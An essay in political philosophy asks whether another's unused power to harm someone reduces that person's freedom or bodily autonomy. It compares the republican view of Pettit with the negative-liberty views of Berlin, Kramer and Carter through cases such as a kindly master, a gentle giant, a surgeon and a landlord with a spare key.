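# Powers held and powers used: whether another's unused capacity to harm you diminishes your freedom and bodily autonomy

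## What is the difference between holding a power and using it, and why ask it about the body?

A person can have the power to harm someone and never use it. Political philosophers disagree about whether that unused power still diminishes the other person's freedom, security, standing as an equal, or authority over their own body. According to Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026), the Romans saw the slave as the model of an unfree person, however much latitude the master gave. Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, is the best-known modern defender of this view. In an interview, Mounk's *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, he traces the rival view to Jeremy Bentham in the late eighteenth century, for whom being free meant only that nobody restrained or constrained you. On Bentham's view, a slave whose master does not interfere with him is free.

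### Three cases

The first example is a slave whose master is gentle, easy to fool, and lets him do more or less as he pleases. For years, the master never hits him or gives him an unwelcome order. The law still entitles the master to beat or sell the slave whenever he likes, and nobody would stop him.

Suppose a neighbour is far stronger than everyone else on the street, similar to the "gentle giant" whom the philosopher Matthew Kramer brought into these debates. He could break anyone's arm, but he has no wish to, and the suggestion would upset him. He has no legal right to touch people either, though the police would probably arrive too late to stop him.

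A patient agrees to have his appendix out. While he is unconscious, for about an hour, the surgeon could do almost anything to his body without his resisting, objecting or even knowing. She only takes out the appendix and closes the wound.

The master, the neighbour and the surgeon each have a *power held*, which is a capacity to affect someone that they can choose to exercise, whether or not they ever do. *Power used* is the same capacity being exercised. The master and the neighbour hold powers that they do not use. The surgeon uses her power to cut where the patient agreed to it, and holds, unused, the power to cut him anywhere else. The master's power comes from the law, the neighbour's from his physical strength, and the surgeon's largely from the patient, who granted it to her for an hour.

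People sometimes object to a power even after its holder has stopped using it. In the 1760s the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on the American colonies, but passed a companion act declaring its right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. In Pettit's account to Mounk, the colonists objected that Parliament still claimed to be their master, even though it had proved a kindly one.

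In a real case of the opposite kind, surgeons used a power that their patient had told them not to use. Mary Schloendorff entered New York Hospital in January 1908 with a stomach complaint. The doctors found a lump and wanted to examine her under ether. She agreed to the examination but, by her account, told the house physician, a nurse and the doctor giving the gas that there must be no operation. While she was unconscious, a surgeon removed a tumour. Gangrene developed in her left arm, because of the operation according to her witnesses, and she lost some of her fingers. Judge Benjamin Cardozo's opinion in *Schloendorff v. The Society of the New York Hospital* (1914), in the Court of Appeals of New York, became a standard reference in medical ethics. He wrote that competent adults have "a right to determine what shall be done" to their bodies, and that operating on them without consent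 is an assault, except in emergencies when the patient is unconscious and cannot wait. Schloendorff still lost, because she had sued the hospital and the court held that the wrong was the doctors' own. The doctors denied her story, and the judges assumed it was true only for the purposes of the appeal, but Lombardo's *The Craze for Legal Proceedings* (2025) uses the hospital's own archive to show that it almost certainly was.

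Before the first cut, Schloendorff's surgeons had the same physical power over her that any surgeon has over an anaesthetised patient. Her complaint was about how they used that power. It is much less obvious whether patients whose surgeons keep to the agreement have anything to complain about.

### Interference, and where threats belong

Philosophers usually describe these powers as powers of *interference*. For Pettit, an agent interferes with someone's choice by removing an option, replacing it with another (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) illustrates the first three with a bicycle. If I run over your bicycle, I remove the option of riding it. If I slash the tyre, I replace that option with riding it after a repair. If I tell you that only idiots ride bicycles,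 and you are credulous, I misrepresent the option. Some theorists, including Kramer and Ian Carter, count only the removal of an option as interference.

An agent has *power over a person* when it holds a power that it could choose to use and whose use would interfere with that person. Storms and diseases also injure people, but they don't have power over anyone in this sense because they can't choose.

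Threats are hard to class as either a power held or a power used. The robber who says "Your money or your life!" has not touched his victim, but he has changed the victim's options. A minute ago the victim could safely keep his money, and now he faces death if he does. That is reason enough to class the threat as a power used, even though the robber is still holding the violence in reserve.

Hillel Steiner, a libertarian with an unusually strict idea of freedom, would deny that a robber's threat restricts the victim's freedom. *Positive and Negative Liberty* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) explains that, on his view, a person is unfree to do something only when doing it is physically impossible. The victim can still refuse, and becomes unfree only when the robber carries out the threat. Oddly, criminal law would then seem to leave the freedom of law-abiding people untouched, because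 it works mostly by threatening punishment. Carter responds by counting combinations of actions. The victim can keep the money or go home this evening, but cannot do both, so the threat reduces their overall freedom even though it prevents neither action on its own.

A boss who has dismissed other people at will, but has never hinted at dismissing you, is harder to classify as holding or using his power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses such a boss to show how past uses of power can shape a relationship in which the power is now unused. He only holds the power over you, but because he has used it on your colleagues, you do whatever he tells you, much as you would if he had threatened you.

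### Berlin's two concepts of liberty, and domination

The modern debate about freedom takes its vocabulary from the Oxford philosopher Isaiah Berlin. His *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969), first delivered as a lecture in 1958, defines *negative liberty* as "the area within which a man can act unobstructed by others". Only other people can shrink it. Someone who cannot jump ten feet in the air or follow Hegel is not unfree for that reason, and a person too poor to buy bread is unfree only if the poverty comes from arrangements other people have made. Berlin wavers over whether the obstruction has to be intended. He writes that coercion is deliberate, yet a page later the test of oppression is the part others play in frustrating a person's wishes, "with or without the intention of doing so". He is firmer in holding that freedom depends on how many doors are open to a person, including the ones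 they never try. Otherwise, as Pettit's *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom* (2009) reconstructs the argument, a prisoner could set himself free by ceasing to want to go out.

*Positive liberty* is being your own master. In a 1962 television interview, Berlin described it as being "governed by myself and not pushed around by other people" (transcribed in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library).

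Berlin saw that his negative concept of liberty is compatible with a ruler who has enormous power but seldom uses it. A liberal-minded despot might allow his subjects a great deal of personal freedom, perhaps more than some democracies do. Berlin treats "Who governs me?" and "How far does government interfere with me?" as logically separate questions, and negative liberty concerns the second. The despot is like the kindly master, but with power over a whole country. Berlin does think self-government may, on the whole, protect civil liberties better than other regimes, but that is a claim about what tends to happen under different governments.

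The despot's subjects and the master's slave both live under *domination*. A person is dominated when another agent has the power to interfere with them at will, without an effective check by or for the people subject to that power. Older texts call such power "arbitrary", which can mislead. Pettit uses the word descriptively to mean unchecked, so a power can be arbitrary even if its holder would only ever use it for good reasons. By this definition the kindly master dominates his slave. Whether the slave is therefore unfree is a further question, and so is whether the strong neighbour dominates anybody, given that the law would punish him for using his strength against them. Some theorists reject this definition and reserve "domination" for power that someone exercises or abuses.

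### Why the body

A power to harm can extend to a person's money, job or reputation. A power to harm the body raises two concerns that are easily confused. *Bodily autonomy* is a person's authority to decide what is done to and with their own body. *Personal autonomy* is wider. It means governing one's life by one's own reasons and values or, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, by considerations that are not "simply imposed externally" on one.

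In *Informed Consent*, the philosopher David Archard (2008) gives an example that separates bodily autonomy from personal autonomy. Someone takes a swab from the open mouth of a sleeping person, without pain, injury, force or lies. Archard supposes that most people will think the sleeper has been wronged. But she is as able as before to choose whom to marry, what work to do and which religion to follow, if any. Archard concludes that the wrong is a trespass on her body and does not violate her autonomy in the sense that concerns leading a life. In the terms used here, the swab overrides her bodily autonomy but hardly affects her personal autonomy. Conversely, parents who lie to a daughter for years about what she is capable of may change the course of her life without touching her body.

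An unused power might therefore affect a person's authority over his body without affecting his plans for his life. If the patient never learns how exposed he was, it is hard to see how the exposure interfered with those plans. His authority over his body is less simple, because a person can go untouched without having the final say over whether anyone touches them. The slave's master has that say in law even if he never uses it, while the strong neighbour has only physical strength.

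The question is pressing because everyone is within reach of someone who could injure them. In *Laws and Morals* (1961), a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart lists this among a handful of truisms that explain why every society needs rules against violence. People are sometimes inclined to attack one another and are normally vulnerable to attack. Hart remarks that this might have been otherwise, since some animals have shells that make them practically immune to their own kind. He adds that human beings are roughly equal in strength, so nobody can subdue the rest for long without help: "Even the strongest must sleep at times". Even a strong man's neighbours could injure him while he sleeps, and a surgeon could injure a patient who has agreed to be made unconscious.

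If the mere capacity of others to injure you took away your authority over your own body, nobody would ever have had that authority, and the idea of bodily autonomy could not distinguish a slave from a free citizen. If unused capacities never counted, a slave with a kindly master would have full bodily autonomy until the master changed his mind. Both results are uncomfortable. Unless one of them is right after all, it seems that some unused powers matter and others do not, and the difficulty is to say which and why.

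### Four answers

The simplest answer is that an unused power doesn't reduce anyone's freedom or authority over their own body. People lose these only when someone acts on them or, in some versions of the view, threatens to. Slavery is still an abomination on this view because of what masters have done with their power, but a slave whose master never uses it has been lucky.

Many defenders of negative liberty, including Carter and Kramer, give a different answer. They think an unused power matters to the extent that it is likely to be used. On this view, what a person is free to do depends partly on the chance that others would stop them if they tried, and living under someone's unchecked power generally raises that chance. The strong neighbour reduces a person's freedom by almost nothing if he really is as gentle as he seems. The kindly master reduces it more if there is a fair chance that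 his temper will worsen or that his heir will be brutal.

Pettit and other republicans (named for the Roman republic, not a party) hold that a power takes away freedom whenever it is uncontrolled, however unlikely its use. Pettit writes P(Int if A) for the probability that another person would interfere if you chose option A. In the view he attributes to Berlin, you are free in a choice when that probability is low for every option. Pettit requires it to stay low even if the other person turned hostile, and he writes this second probability as P(Int if A & H). With the kindly master, the first probability may be close to zero while the second is close to one. With the strong neighbour, the second depends on how well the law and the other neighbours would restrain him if he became dangerous.

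The remaining answer is that an unused power, when it matters, matters because it sets one person above another, rather than because it reduces anyone's freedom. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose work Pettit is answering, argues that everyone has a claim against being ranked beneath someone else in a social hierarchy, a condition he calls *subordination*. Two neighbours of equal strength could each put the other in hospital, but on this account neither has a complaint about the other's strength, since neither stands above the other. The slave does have a complaint about his master's power, and would still have one if it were proved that his master will never hurt him.

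Some of these answers are compatible. Someone could hold both that the slave loses no freedom while his master leaves him alone and that having a master seriously wrongs him.

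## When does someone really have a power to harm that they never use?

People who argue about the kindly master assume he has a power over his slave that he never uses. But David Hume called the distinction between a power and its exercise "wholly frivolous". If he was right, a master who never hits his slave has no power to hit him.

### Two mistakes about power

Most people who write about power today disagree with Hume. In *Power: A Radical View*, Lukes (2021) defines having power very generally as being able to make, receive or resist a change. Human powers are usually what Anthony Kenny called two-way powers, which their holders can choose not to exercise. Gilabert makes this choice part of the definition in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, where he says that agents have power with respect to an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. A man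 who accidentally falls into a pond displaces water, but that is a fact about his body rather than something he can do as an agent.

Peter Morriss's *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987) describes two ways of losing sight of this. The *exercise fallacy* equates a power with its use. American political scientists such as Robert Dahl committed it when they identified power with winning political decisions. By that measure, someone whom nobody dares to oppose has no power, because he never has a contest to win. Lukes, who became known for criticizing these political scientists, now admits that he made the same mistake. His 1974 definition was that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a manner contrary to B's interests. This covers only the harmful use of power, and Lukes calls it "entirely unsatisfactory". If it were a definition of power itself, the kindly master would have no power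 over his slave until he first mistreated him.

The *vehicle fallacy* equates a power with the resources behind it, such as money, soldiers or muscles. Lukes's example is the United States, which had military superiority in Vietnam and in postwar Iraq but found that this was not the same as having power there. The same mistake is easy to make about the strong neighbour. His power depends on his muscles, but they give him no power over someone who lives behind a steel door or in another country.

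Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, objects that this is not a fallacy if we measure resources relationally. What money can do for its owner depends on how much other people have, and muscles seem to work the same way, since the neighbour's strength would count for little on a street of giants. This is a fair point about how to measure muscles and guns, but weighing a resource against everything others could use to counter it more or less amounts to working out what its holder can do, which was Morriss's original question.

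The German philosopher Rainer Forst restricts power differently, defining it as a capacity to move people by influencing what they take to be reasons. On his view, a dictator who threatens to shoot a dissident exercises power, but one who actually shoots him has probably lost it, because he is now treating the dissident as a mere object. This restriction seems to exclude some cases about the body, since a surgeon could not exercise power over an anaesthetised patient, who is unable to consider reasons. Gilabert argues that physical force has to count as power. A threat to kill works only if the victim believes the other person really can kill, so the threat depends on a power that has nothing to do with reasons. Dictators also sometimes buy rifles simply to kill their opponents, whether or not the killing deters anyone else.

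### What someone can do here and now

A surgeon on a train could take out an appendix in any ordinary operating theatre, but she can't do it on the train because she has no theatre, instruments or patient. In Morriss's terms, she has the *ability* to operate but not the *ableness*. Lukes finds these terms artificial and writes instead of "context-transcending" and "context-bound" ability. He adds that an agent's ableness is greatest when nothing stands in the way, while ability shows in how many obstacles the agent could overcome. A clumsy burglar has plenty of ableness if the house is unlocked, while an expert safe-breaker in a prison cell has ability that he cannot use.

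Whether somebody could hurt you tonight depends on their ableness, but their ability still matters if you are planning further ahead, because circumstances change. Lukes remarks that people have rough mental maps of what others could do to them, and that these maps need to include what others might do under pressure or when acting irrationally.

It is tempting to say that an unused power is only a possibility, and so not yet a fact about the world. Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, shows what is wrong with this. A glass standing on a shelf is fragile now, even though it is not breaking. Its disposition to break is actual, and only the manifestation is missing. A prison wall, likewise, is impenetrable while the prisoner is asleep. (Goldwater goes on to argue that the wall also interferes with the sleeping prisoner, which is a further claim.)

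Moving from glasses to people raises two complications. First, dispositions hold under certain conditions. Dowding notes that when people call a glass fragile, they have in mind the temperatures at which they handle it. A claim that someone has a power to harm must likewise specify what stays the same when we imagine the harm. Second, the claim must assume something about the person's will, because what a person does, unlike whether a dropped glass breaks, depends on what he decides.

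### The Can Do test

Kolodny formulated a test that handles both complications. He does not endorse it, but he thinks it captures what republicans and like-minded Kantians should mean when they object to being in someone else's power. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, calls it the "Can Do" test. An invasion is a specific obstacle to someone's choices, such as an assault. B has the power to invade A if and only if he would invade her if he willed to, with everything else, including what all other agents will, kept as it actually is as far as possible.

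What B in fact wants makes no difference, and nor does his opinion of the power. John Stuart Mill deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife, and he could not get rid of it without reforming the law. He had it all the same, as Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, points out, because he could have got his way with her if he had wanted to. (People who could not bring themselves to do harm are a harder case.)

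The strong neighbour is alone on the street with the woman from next door, and he wants only to say good morning. If he decided instead to break her arm, she would be no stronger, the street would still be empty, and the police would still be willing to come but would need ten minutes. He would succeed, so he has the power to break her arm even though he doesn't want to.

The police would arrest him afterwards, and the prospect of arrest might have stopped him from ever forming the intention. The test leaves out this kind of deterrence because it starts by supposing that he has formed the intention. Pettit gives penalties more weight. He says a penalty replaces an option, so that "break her arm" becomes "break her arm and go to prison", and he counts this among the external checks that can contain one person's domination of another. We can bring the test closer to his view by changing what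 the neighbour wills. If he wills to break her arm and get away with it, and the police are good at their job, he fails. So he may have the power to injure her, but not to do so with impunity. Republicans who think the criminal law protects people from one another must mostly have impunity in mind, since the police are rarely present when an attack begins.

Now suppose that they are. A police officer stands between the two neighbours, strong enough to stop an attack and determined to do so. The neighbour wills to break the woman's arm, the officer's determination stays as it is, and the officer pulls him away. While the officer is there, the neighbour lacks the power. If one let the officer's will vary as well, one could imagine him stepping aside, and the neighbour would have the power after all. Simpson explains that other people's wills have to stay fixed for exactly this reason, since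 otherwise nobody could rely on the state for protection against private attackers. But the officer is an agent too. Suppose that he willed to hit the woman with his baton. Unless a colleague would stop him, he succeeds, so the woman is now safe from her neighbour and within the power of her protector. (Simpson's own complaint about the test is that it takes agents one at a time, and so misses those who could harm someone only by combining.)

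The case of a man sitting across the room with an unloaded gun is less clear. Suppose he willed to shoot the woman. If there is no ammunition in the house, nothing happens when he pulls the trigger, so he has no power to shoot her. Inferring that power from the gun would be the vehicle fallacy. If there are cartridges in the kitchen drawer, he can fetch them, load and fire. The test holds everything else fixed but still lets him walk to the kitchen, because that is up to him. Whether he shoots her then depends on whether she is still there when he comes back. A definite answer requires a time limit, which the test as Simpson states it does not contain.

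If the woman believes the empty gun is loaded, the man can threaten her with it and she will probably hand over her purse. Pettit's definition of interference includes credible threats, so the man has the power to interfere with her choices even though he cannot shoot her.

Finally, take someone who has no gun but might acquire one next year. If he decided today to shoot the woman and everything else stayed the same, she would come to no harm. Pettit distinguishes "possible-for" from "possible-that". It is possible *for* someone with a loaded gun to shoot her, whereas it is possible *that* someone who might get a gun will become able to. Pettit thinks she has reason to worry in both situations, and more reason the likelier the shooting is. But he thinks she has a further complaint in the first situation, because she is actually under someone's power, however unlikely that person is to shoot.

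### Readiness and knowledge

Pettit also requires that a power over someone be "more or less ready to be exercised", a phrase Simpson quotes, so nobody dominates you merely because he might develop superhuman powers. This condition supplies the time limit missing from the case of the unloaded gun. The man's capacity is surely ready enough if the cartridges are in the kitchen drawer, but surely not if he would have to order them from abroad.

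There is no obvious place to draw the line between the drawer and the foreign supplier. This matters because, in Pettit's theory, readiness affects more than how worried the woman should be, which is a matter of degree. It also affects whether she has a complaint that no reassurance about probabilities can remove. It is strange that she should gain or lose such a complaint because of how far the man would have to walk. Perhaps the complaint also comes in degrees, and grows stronger as the means of harming her become easier to reach.

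The other limit concerns knowledge. Suppose a hospital visitor is leaning beside an unmarked switch, unaware that it controls the ventilator in the next bed. In the terms of Pettit's *Domination and Subordination*, he has a "material power" of interfering with the patient but not a power of interference, because people who do not know that they have the means to interfere are, strictly speaking, unable to. Pettit imposes this condition only on the holder of the power. The person under it need not know about it, and may discover years later how badly placed they were. An anaesthetised patient can therefore be in the surgeon's power without ever knowing it.

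The knowledge condition has some merit. A man who does not know the combination of a safe is physically able to dial the right numbers, but he cannot open the safe at will. The visitor's ignorance is shallower, because if he decided to harm the patient he would presumably look around for a way, and the switch is next to his elbow. Kolodny similarly objects that an agent's ignorance of his own power is hardly an external constraint on him, which is what republicans normally demand, and that the power is likely to come to light. Pettit regards the first objection as beside the point. He grants the second, but takes it to show only that domination is likely to arise, not that it already exists. His answer is consistent, but it has the odd result that a patient can come to be dominated because a visitor reads a label. Pettit needs the condition mainly for a different problem, that of groups whose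 members could combine against someone but do not realise it.

### Powers that work without any act

A power can affect people before its holder does anything, because they often change what they do in response to what the holder could do to them. This complicates the distinction drawn so far between idle powers and powers in use. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. Lukes's example is censorship under authoritarian regimes, where writers and journalists leave out whatever they expect the authorities to punish, so the authorities don't need to ban it. He thinks such a power is greater than one whose holder has to keep using it, because it requires almost nothing from its holder.

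Some theorists have resisted calling this power. The political philosopher Brian Barry wanted to distinguish people who succeed by exercising power from people who merely benefit from what others do. Dowding says that people whose place in society regularly brings them such benefits have "systematic luck". Abizadeh replies with the example of a mafia godfather whose henchmen murder, on his behalf, a police officer who was building a case against him. The godfather gave no order and did not know about the investigation, but the henchmen worked out what he would want. The murder depended on his preferences, so he was not just lucky. If he had been the sort of man who would want the officer alive, the henchmen would have left the officer alone. Abizadeh contrasts him with someone whose neighbour happens to splash water on their parched plants. The owner welcomes the water, but the neighbour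 would have splashed it whatever the owner preferred.

In one version of the story, the henchmen obey because they expect the godfather to kill them if they fail him. Such an expectation often comes from what the powerful person has done before, as when a boss has dismissed other people but never mentioned dismissal to you. It can also come from the person's position. Abizadeh imagines the owner of a giant corporation who would move it abroad if taxes rose, just to maximise his profits. He has never done so or threatened to, but the government knows what people in his position do, so it keeps taxes low.

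The power may rest on belief alone. If the vengeful godfather secretly lost the means to kill disloyal henchmen, they would keep obeying him as long as they thought he could still kill them. Thomas Hobbes wrote in the seventeenth century that "reputation of power is power", which seems right about obedience but less true of power over bodies. A godfather who can no longer have a henchman killed has lost that power over the man's life, even if the man still follows his orders. People can also be wrong about what would happen if they did not comply, and Lukes notes that anticipated reactions may rest on misplaced fears. A woman who crosses the road whenever she sees the gentle giant is right about his strength but mistaken about his character, and he may never learn that she is avoiding him.

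### Latent, known and exercised

Suppose a landlord has kept a copy of the key to a tenant's flat. He knows he has it, but the tenant does not. Nobody else would stop him from using it at night, so he could enter her bedroom if he chose to. His power is ready to use but entirely *latent*, and she sleeps as well as she would if the key did not exist.

Then she finds out about the key. He still does nothing, but she starts putting a chair against the door, and when the boiler breaks she decides not to make a fuss. The power is now *known and adjusted to*. Her losses are real and she could list them, even though the landlord may never intend to act. A braver tenant might learn about the key and carry on as before. Pettit makes the same point about domination in general, that courage or defiance can keep a person from fearing a power they have good reason to fear.

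The landlord exercises his power when he lets himself into his tenant's home, or when he threatens to do so if she complains again, because a credible threat is already a use of the power.

These grades measure how far a power has entered someone's life, not how much damage it could do. A surgeon's power to kill her patient can stay latent throughout an operation, while an older brother may exercise his power to pinch every afternoon. A power also doesn't have to pass through the grades in order. If the landlord had come in on the first night, the tenant would have had no time to adjust. While she didn't know about the key, it didn't keep her awake or stop her from getting repairs, and anyone who thinks she had already lost something has to explain what.

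## Does an unused power to harm reduce freedom from interference?

While the tenant didn't know about the spare key, her landlord did nothing to her, and she changed nothing because of him. The oldest version of negative liberty implies that she lost no freedom. Thomas Hobbes thought that an obstacle makes people unfree only if it stops them from doing something they have a will to do. *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality* (Moen, 2023) retells his example of a locked tennis court, where the lock takes freedom only from those who have decided to play.

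On Hobbes's view, a person kept from playing tennis could regain his freedom by losing the desire to play. Berlin avoided this result by also counting the open options that a person never tries. He can be read as otherwise agreeing with Hobbes that an option stays open until somebody closes it, so a power that nobody uses reduces nobody's freedom. On this reading, a slave with a kindly master is free to do whatever the master happens to leave open to him.

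If a person's freedom depends on options she never takes, it must also depend on what would happen if she tried to take them, and that is often up to other people.

### Doors that someone would shut

Suppose you are sitting in a room with an open door, and I will lock it if you get up to leave. You can't leave, even though I haven't done anything yet. Moen (2020), in *The Republican Dilemma*, takes this example from Steiner and calls it subjunctive prevention. So even if only physical prevention reduces freedom, you can be unfree before anyone acts.

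Kramer's definitions in *Freedom and the Rule of Law* (2010) include such cases. A person is free to do something if and only if she is able to do it. She is unfree to do it if and only if other people's actions, or their dispositions to act, prevent her from doing something she could otherwise do, whether or not she tries. This leaves a third category, mere inability. Kramer cannot run a mile in under three minutes, but nobody is stopping him. He needs this category because he wants to measure freedom, and counting inabilities as either freedom or unfreedom would overwhelm the measurement. They are endless, since nobody can fly around the galaxy once, or twice, or three times.

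The definitions also apply to things that happen to a person's body. Kramer's "do something" includes being in a condition and undergoing a process, so people can be free or unfree to keep both kidneys, or to sleep through the night with nobody else in the room. They can be free or unfree without knowing it. Kramer criticises the historian Quentin Skinner for apparently holding that people are unfree only if they know someone has prevented them. If the landlord was going to let himself in that night, the tenant was already unfree to sleep undisturbed, even while she was still sound asleep.

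On Kramer's approach, a tenant is free if her landlord is never going to let himself in. Her freedom depends on what he would actually do, which depends largely on what he wants. Under the Can Do test, his wants are irrelevant, and what matters is what he would achieve if he willed it.

### Counting combinations of actions

Carter and Kramer nevertheless argue that even the slave of a fairly kind master has lost some freedom. Carter answered the robber example by counting combinations of actions, and the same answer works for a master who would punish defiance. Suppose the master would lock a defiant slave in a shed for the weekend. The slave can defy him or visit a sister on Sunday, but not both. In Kramer's terms, domination removes many combinations of options that a person could otherwise exercise together or in sequence, so it reduces her overall freedom even if she never disobeys.

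Probability matters because most of these combinations lie in the future. Boccacci (2023), in *Domination and Freedom*, explains that you are either free to do something now or not, depending on whether somebody prevents you. For an action next week, there is only some chance that somebody will prevent it. A person's overall freedom therefore depends on which combinations of actions she could perform, each weighted by the chance that nobody will prevent it.

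Suppose a slave can complain about the food at noon or stay silent, and in the evening can leave the estate for a few hours or stay. This gives four possible sequences, which we can assume matter equally. His master tolerates a complaint or an outing on its own, but there is a 0.6 chance that he would stop a slave who had complained from going out. Compare a villager who has the same choices and lives near a harmless giant. Since even the giant's restraint isn't quite certain, suppose there is a 0.001 chance that he would block any given sequence.

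| Sequence | Chance it stays open under the master | Chance it stays open near the giant |
|---|---|---|
| Speak, then leave | 0.4 | 0.999 |
| Speak, then stay | 1 | 0.999 |
| Stay silent, then leave | 1 | 0.999 |
| Stay silent, then stay | 1 | 0.999 |
| Total out of 4 | 3.4 | 3.996 |

The slave loses 0.6 of a sequence and the villager 0.004, so the master reduces the slave's freedom 150 times as much as the giant reduces the villager's. The slave has already lost this freedom at the start of the day, even if he was always going to keep quiet and stay at home, and even if the master does nothing all day. A gentler master, with only a 0.05 chance of stopping him, would leave him 3.95 sequences, and the loss disappears only if that chance is zero.

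The real proposals are more complicated. Kramer's measure is a fraction that also accounts for what other people prevent. Kramer gives extra weight to more important freedoms, while Carter and Steiner prefer to count physical possibilities without ranking them.

Pettit objects that, on the negative view of liberty, people could free themselves by flattering the powerful. Kramer answers with the example of Barry the Bully, who won't let Ernest eat an apple until Ernest has spent some time flattering him. Moen explains that the flattery gives Ernest no new freedom, because he was free from the start to eat the apple later, after flattering Barry, and was never free to eat it without doing so.

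The slave's case can show the same thing. If he can first choose at breakfast whether to flatter his master, and flattery guarantees permission to go out, there are eight sequences, and only one (no flattery, then speak, then leave) is at risk. His total is 7.4 out of 8, and he can't raise it by deciding to flatter.

This is a good reply as long as we count the slave's options before he flatters his master. Once he has done so, all four remaining sequences are open to him, and we count no loss until he next needs a favour. To answer Pettit fully, Carter and Kramer have to measure freedom over a period long enough to capture his constant need to flatter.

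### The gentle giant

Kramer's best-known example is meant to show that a power can be enormous and still take away almost no freedom. In Kramer's 2010 version, a man is strong enough to mistreat and exploit everybody around him, but he is a diffident recluse who is firmly unwilling to do so. His power could instead come from talents or a lineage that would attract loyal followers if he let them gather. Since he wants nothing from other people, they don't have to adjust their behaviour to suit him. Boccacci retells the original version, from Kramer's book *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), in which a giant of superior strength and intelligence could subjugate her whole village. She loathes the idea and goes to live in far-off hills to avoid meeting anyone.

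Kramer rejects the republican claim that merely having the capacity to dominate people is enough to take away their freedom. If that were true, he argues, the recluse would have severely curtailed the freedom of everyone nearby, which he thinks distorts the situation. The chance of serious interference is practically nil, so the loss of overall freedom is not significant, though he does not say it is exactly zero, which fits the villager's 0.004. On this view, only the probable use of a power takes away freedom.

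In the version with the hills, the giant has gone away, so her power is less ready to use, and a reader might think the villagers free because of the distance and not because of her character. Boccacci quotes an example by Boudewijn de Bruin that avoids this problem. Sue can reach her flat only by lift, and she lives in a country where the law has collapsed. Tania stands in front of the lift button and could easily keep Sue out, but steps aside whenever Sue approaches. De Bruin concludes that Sue has exactly as much negative liberty as she would if Tania did not exist, but less republican freedom.

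It is harder to believe that Sue has lost nothing than that the villagers have lost nothing. But most of us would expect somebody who plants herself in front of the only lift button in a lawless city to cause trouble sooner or later, and we have to ignore that expectation when judging the example. Carter and Kramer can attribute any remaining unease to a risk that de Bruin has ruled out, while a republican can attribute it to Tania's power and say it would remain even if we were certain that she will always step aside. Both sides expect us to feel uneasy, so the example can't settle which is right.

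### Actual, possible or probable interference

The philosophers Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson put the choice between these views more generally in *Freedom from Fear* (2007), which Goldwater quotes. You would like to paint your house white, but a city ordinance forbids it. If only actual interference takes away freedom, you lose yours when the constable knocks on the door with his handcuffs. That seems too late, because the ordinance had affected what you could do long before. If possible interference is enough, you lose it whenever there is any chance that a constable might appear. That seems too early, since the chance may be tiny. Goodin and Jackson therefore define freedom as the absence of *probable* external impediments. Carter and Kramer hold a similar view about overall freedom. (Whether exposing somebody's body to a risk can wrong them in some other way is a separate question.)

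Goldwater thinks that Goodin and Jackson gave up on actual interference too soon because they assumed that it begins when the constable knocks. If a cell wall interfered only with prisoners who pushed against it, a prisoner could free himself by sitting still, and a citizen could likewise free himself from a law by obeying it. Goldwater concludes that the wall interferes with the prisoner continuously, and that the ordinance interferes with the homeowner for as long as it is in force. A ring of human guards would confine the prisoner just as well. A law that nobody enforces, like a cell with loose bars, need not take away anyone's freedom.

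Goldwater argues that there cannot be a slave whose master never interferes with him. If the master would not let him take a job elsewhere, keep his children from being sold, or stop being a slave, the master interferes with him. If the master would allow all this, Goldwater says, the man is no longer a slave. People who think they can imagine a slave without any interference are probably imagining one who no longer wants the things his master would refuse. The law also forbids slaves to do many things even with their masters' permission, just as a Mafia don's permission to murder someone doesn't make you free to do it.

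In any real slave society, a slave with a kind master faces many obstacles that the master did not create and may not be able to remove. The same is true of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, one of Pettit's favourite examples. Her husband dotes on her and denies her nothing that a banker's wife would normally ask for, but nineteenth-century marriage law still closes many options to her.

Goldwater's argument that the lucky slave is impossible is less convincing. A master who would free his slave on request has not freed him yet. Until the slave asks, he is still a slave, and his master would not interfere with anything he might try. Goldwater treats what the master would allow as what he has already allowed. The laws that bind slaves whatever their masters want do not fully solve this problem, because we can imagine a slave society where the law only enforces the master's wishes.

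Goldwater's view also settles little about powers that do not come from the law. The woman next door can walk past her strong neighbour whenever she likes, so he is not much like a wall. Goldwater says the account is neutral about a wife who has equal legal rights but whose husband dominates her, and about an employee who can't refuse the boss's requests. If they are unfree, we can call whatever makes them so an enduring interference, and if they can leave without serious harm, we can say that the obstacles are too weak to count. That may be fair about marriages and jobs, but it leaves open whether the neighbour's unused strength is an obstacle to anybody.

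### Do the rival theories agree in practice?

Carter thinks the dispute with republicans makes less practical difference than it seems. In *How Are Power and Unfreedom Related?* (2008), he defends the *equivalent-judgements thesis*, the view that people who define freedom differently may still give very similar answers when asked who is freer than whom, whether someone's freedom has shrunk, or how freedom is distributed in a society. He does not claim that the definitions mean the same thing or that one is better. The answers might match because both definitions ultimately refer to the same facts, or because unchecked power and probable interference are different things that usually occur together.

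Negative liberty and republican freedom seem to be different things, because the two theories disagree about Kramer's giant, who has unchecked power over others but is unlikely to use it. Kramer uses this disagreement as an objection to republicanism. The theories agree about most masters because most people with unchecked power over others are fairly likely to use it. Kramer himself calls situations like the giant's uncommon.

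Moen's thesis finds that the agreement extends to Pettit's own version of republicanism. Pettit asks only that people be safe enough, by the norms of their own society, to look one another in the eye with no good reason to be afraid or to defer. Moen argues that reliably enforced legal rights make this possible, and that anyone who wants to increase overall negative liberty should want the same rights. A law that protects freedom of movement takes some options away from a person who wants to block the road, because he can no longer both block it and do whatever his punishment would prevent. But even for him, the law very probably makes more combinations of actions possible than it rules out.

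In *Republican freedom and the rule of law*, Christian List accepts that liberals may want such protection too, but not as part of freedom itself. Moen replies that they can want it for the sake of freedom, since it increases the number of things people are likely to be able to do.

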